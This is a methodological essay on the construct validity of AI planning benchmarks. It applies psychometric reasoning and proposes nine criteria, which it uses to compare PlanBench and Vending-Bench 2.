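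Psychologists have rejected tests on these grounds. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed 1936 data on three tests of "social intelligence". The tests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with tests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The data therefore did not support the idea that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept in predicting how closely two benchmarks agreed. Benchmarks of reasoning often correlated as strongly with benchmarks of knowledge as with one another. The method can also detect real distinctions, since it clearly separated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. None of the 56 benchmarks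 was labelled as a test of planning, and the study excluded tasks with more than one turn, so its results suggest only that planning benchmarks may have similar problems.

### Choosing the tasks

Sühr and colleagues know of no widely adopted framework for validating AI benchmarks as measuring instruments. For planning tests, nine criteria would cover most of the problems found in studies of people and models. Four adapt published advice: a stated definition of planning, several dissimilar tasks, renamed and new items, and repeated runs with reported reliability. The other five come from a synthesis of the evidence on planning tests, not from an established standard: matched control tasks, separate scores for plan and execution, a fixed and reported harness, prediction beyond general capability, and enough independent models.

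A definition of planning should say what it excludes as well as what it includes. Without such a definition, nobody can say whether Natural Plan's calendar task, where the answer is a single free time slot, belongs in a planning benchmark. To check the definition, two people who did not write the benchmark could use it to sort the items by whether they need planning, then compare their answers. Writing a definition takes little work, but it may force the developer to make a narrower claim, such as "planning with full information and no opponent".

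The tasks should differ in subject, format and scoring, because similar tasks can agree for reasons unrelated to planning. In APTBench, the two planning tasks with the same kind of question correlated far more strongly than the others did. The check is a matrix like the ones above, which requires several benchmarks. Even then, a weak correlation can be hard to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl note, either test could be flawed or the two could measure different constructs.

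A matched control task requires everything the planning task does except planning. For Blocksworld, the researcher could give the model a finished list of moves and ask where the blocks end up. The model must still read the same rules and track the same blocks, but it doesn't choose the moves. If it gets 95% of the control problems right and 50% of the planning problems, poor tracking is unlikely to explain most of the planning failures. If it gets 50% on both, tracking errors alone could explain those failures. Bean and colleagues similarly advise testing skills such as output formatting separately. Controls roughly double the number of items, and the match is never perfect. For example, planning may require tracking several possible sequences of moves, while the control task follows only one.

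New and renamed problems guard against memorised answers. Developers can keep some problems secret, generate new ones regularly, and compare scores on the old and new sets. Bean and colleagues note that models' scores dropped significantly on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K. The main difficulty is making sure that the new problems are as hard as the old ones. In renamed problems, the new names should be neutral rather than misleading.

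### Running and scoring the test

Repeated runs show how much of a score is luck. If a single run has reliability *r*, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.83. Reliability matters for every other check because noise lowers the correlation between any two tests. But repeating long simulations is expensive. Twenty runs of Vending-Bench 2 would take 60,000 to 120,000 messages for each model. More runs also don't fix a poor choice of tasks. To check for that, a developer can split the tasks in half and see whether the models rank in the same order on both halves.

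A valid test must score the plan and its execution separately, because agents often abandon plans they have just written. One way to get separate scores is to replace the plan and the execution, each in turn, with a better version. The success rates below are invented.

| | The agent carries out the plan | A reliable program carries out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own plan | 40% | 50% |
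| An expert's plan | 75% | 100% |

Giving this agent a better plan raises its success rate by 35 percentage points, while executing its own plan better adds only 10, so planning is the larger obstacle. The experiment requires expert plans and a program that can carry them out, which are easy to arrange for block puzzles but hard for most office work. Researchers should also score any revised plan, since changing a plan can be sensible.

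Testers should use the same harness for every model and report it, because the harness can do some of the planning, as happened when GPT-5.4 passed problems to a conventional planning program. A developer should publish the prompts, tools, memory, token limits and number of attempts, then repeat the test in a second harness to see whether the models keep the same ranking. However, a common harness may suit one company's models better than another's, and it may understate what a model could do with software built for it.

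### Comparing models

A planning score should predict something that general capability does not. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. A planning score that correlated that strongly with models' release dates or sizes would be suspect for the same reason.

To check whether a planning score adds information beyond general ability, researchers could predict agents' success on new projects from a general index, add the planning score, and see whether the predictions improve for models left out of the analysis. They should improve most for projects in which early choices limit later ones. If they improved just as much for work that needs no foresight, the score would probably reflect something else, such as careful instruction following. This check is expensive because it requires work records for many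 models. The general index must also exclude planning benchmarks, or adjusting for it will remove some of the planning ability the researchers want to measure.

Estimating all of these correlations reliably requires enough independent models. The table shows the range of true values that would be consistent with an observed correlation of 0.65 between two planning tests.

| Independent models | Plausible range (95% confidence interval) |
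|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.52 to 0.75 |

A long list of models may contain few independent ones, as the Open LLM Leaderboard does. To account for this, Desai and colleagues grouped their 53 models into 31 families and resampled whole families when calculating margins of error. Their study took about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips, but they have published the scores, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results without repeating that computation.

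Few companies train their own models from scratch, so a sample of 100 independent leading models is unlikely to exist. Adding older and smaller models enlarges the sample but also strengthens the general factor. Experiments that change one demand and retest the same model partly avoid this problem, because they can produce clear results with only a few models.

### The criteria applied to two benchmarks

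PlanBench, the symbolic benchmark, and Vending-Bench 2, the year-long business simulation, have almost opposite strengths.

| Criterion | PlanBench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated definition | Clear but narrow: a valid sequence of actions that reaches the goal | The final bank balance defines business success, not planning |
| Dissimilar tasks | Several tasks, all built on formal puzzles | One business |
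| Matched controls | Partial: checking a given plan uses the same rules | Would need a version where the agent follows a ready-made schedule |
| Fresh and renamed items | Has a disguised version, but it has been public for years | Would need new products, suppliers and patterns of demand |
| Repeated runs | Cheap to repeat | Five runs per model, but more would be expensive |
| Plan and execution | Scores the written plan only | Scores the final result only |
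| Fixed harness | Results depend heavily on whether the model can use a planning program | The agent's tools and notes affect the balance |
| Beyond general capability | Needs comparison with real work across many models | Has been compared with too few real shops |
| Independent models | Easy to run on many | The length of each run makes a large sample expensive |

PlanBench comes closer to a valid test, but only of a narrow skill. It first needs harder problems, because Gemini-3-flash already solves nearly all of the current ones. If most models did that well, their scores would vary too little to correlate with anything. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks from their analysis because the best model scored barely higher than the median model. Harder problems with new names, and a control task about where the blocks end up, would make PlanBench a reasonable test of look-ahead in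 puzzles with full information.

Vending-Bench 2 involves much more strategic planning, but its score is harder to interpret. Andon Labs could vary how much planning the shop requires while keeping the emails, bargaining and arithmetic the same. With next-day delivery, an agent can wait until stock runs low to reorder. With three-week delivery, it has to forecast sales and order early. A large fall in profit between the two versions would suggest weak planning. Even a perfect planner would lose some profit to unpredictable demand, so a well-designed ordering program should run both versions as a baseline.

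If the models that lost least from slow deliveries also did best on PlanBench relative to their control scores, that would be better evidence of a shared planning ability than a correlation between the original scores. The tasks have little in common apart from planning, and the controls would remove much of the effect of general capability.

### When prediction is enough

A company choosing an agent may not care whether a test measures planning. Cronbach and Meehl accept using a test only for prediction. They write that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Cizek likewise argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that support for what a score means is a separate concern from support for how people use it.

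For a stable job with good records, testing agents on past cases is better than relying on any planning benchmark. For example, an online shop that wants an agent to handle refunds can give each candidate 200 past cases that were not in any training data, run each case several times in the software the agent will use, and choose the agent with the best results. The shop doesn't need a definition of planning, a control task or separate scores for plans, and it doesn't matter if the winner is just the most capable model overall.

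Sühr and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, which they attribute to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. It holds that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they rank models reliably. When researchers recreated the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues agree that this makes benchmarks valuable, but add that rankings are stable only when the models have trained on the same data. Competing companies train their agents on different data.

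Without a construct, test scores can also predict behaviour only in situations like those already recorded. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has measured how well the test predicts. Regulators face the same difficulty with the systemic risks of advanced AI. They cannot wait for a series of disasters to find out which planning scores predict them, so they have to reason from what a test measures.
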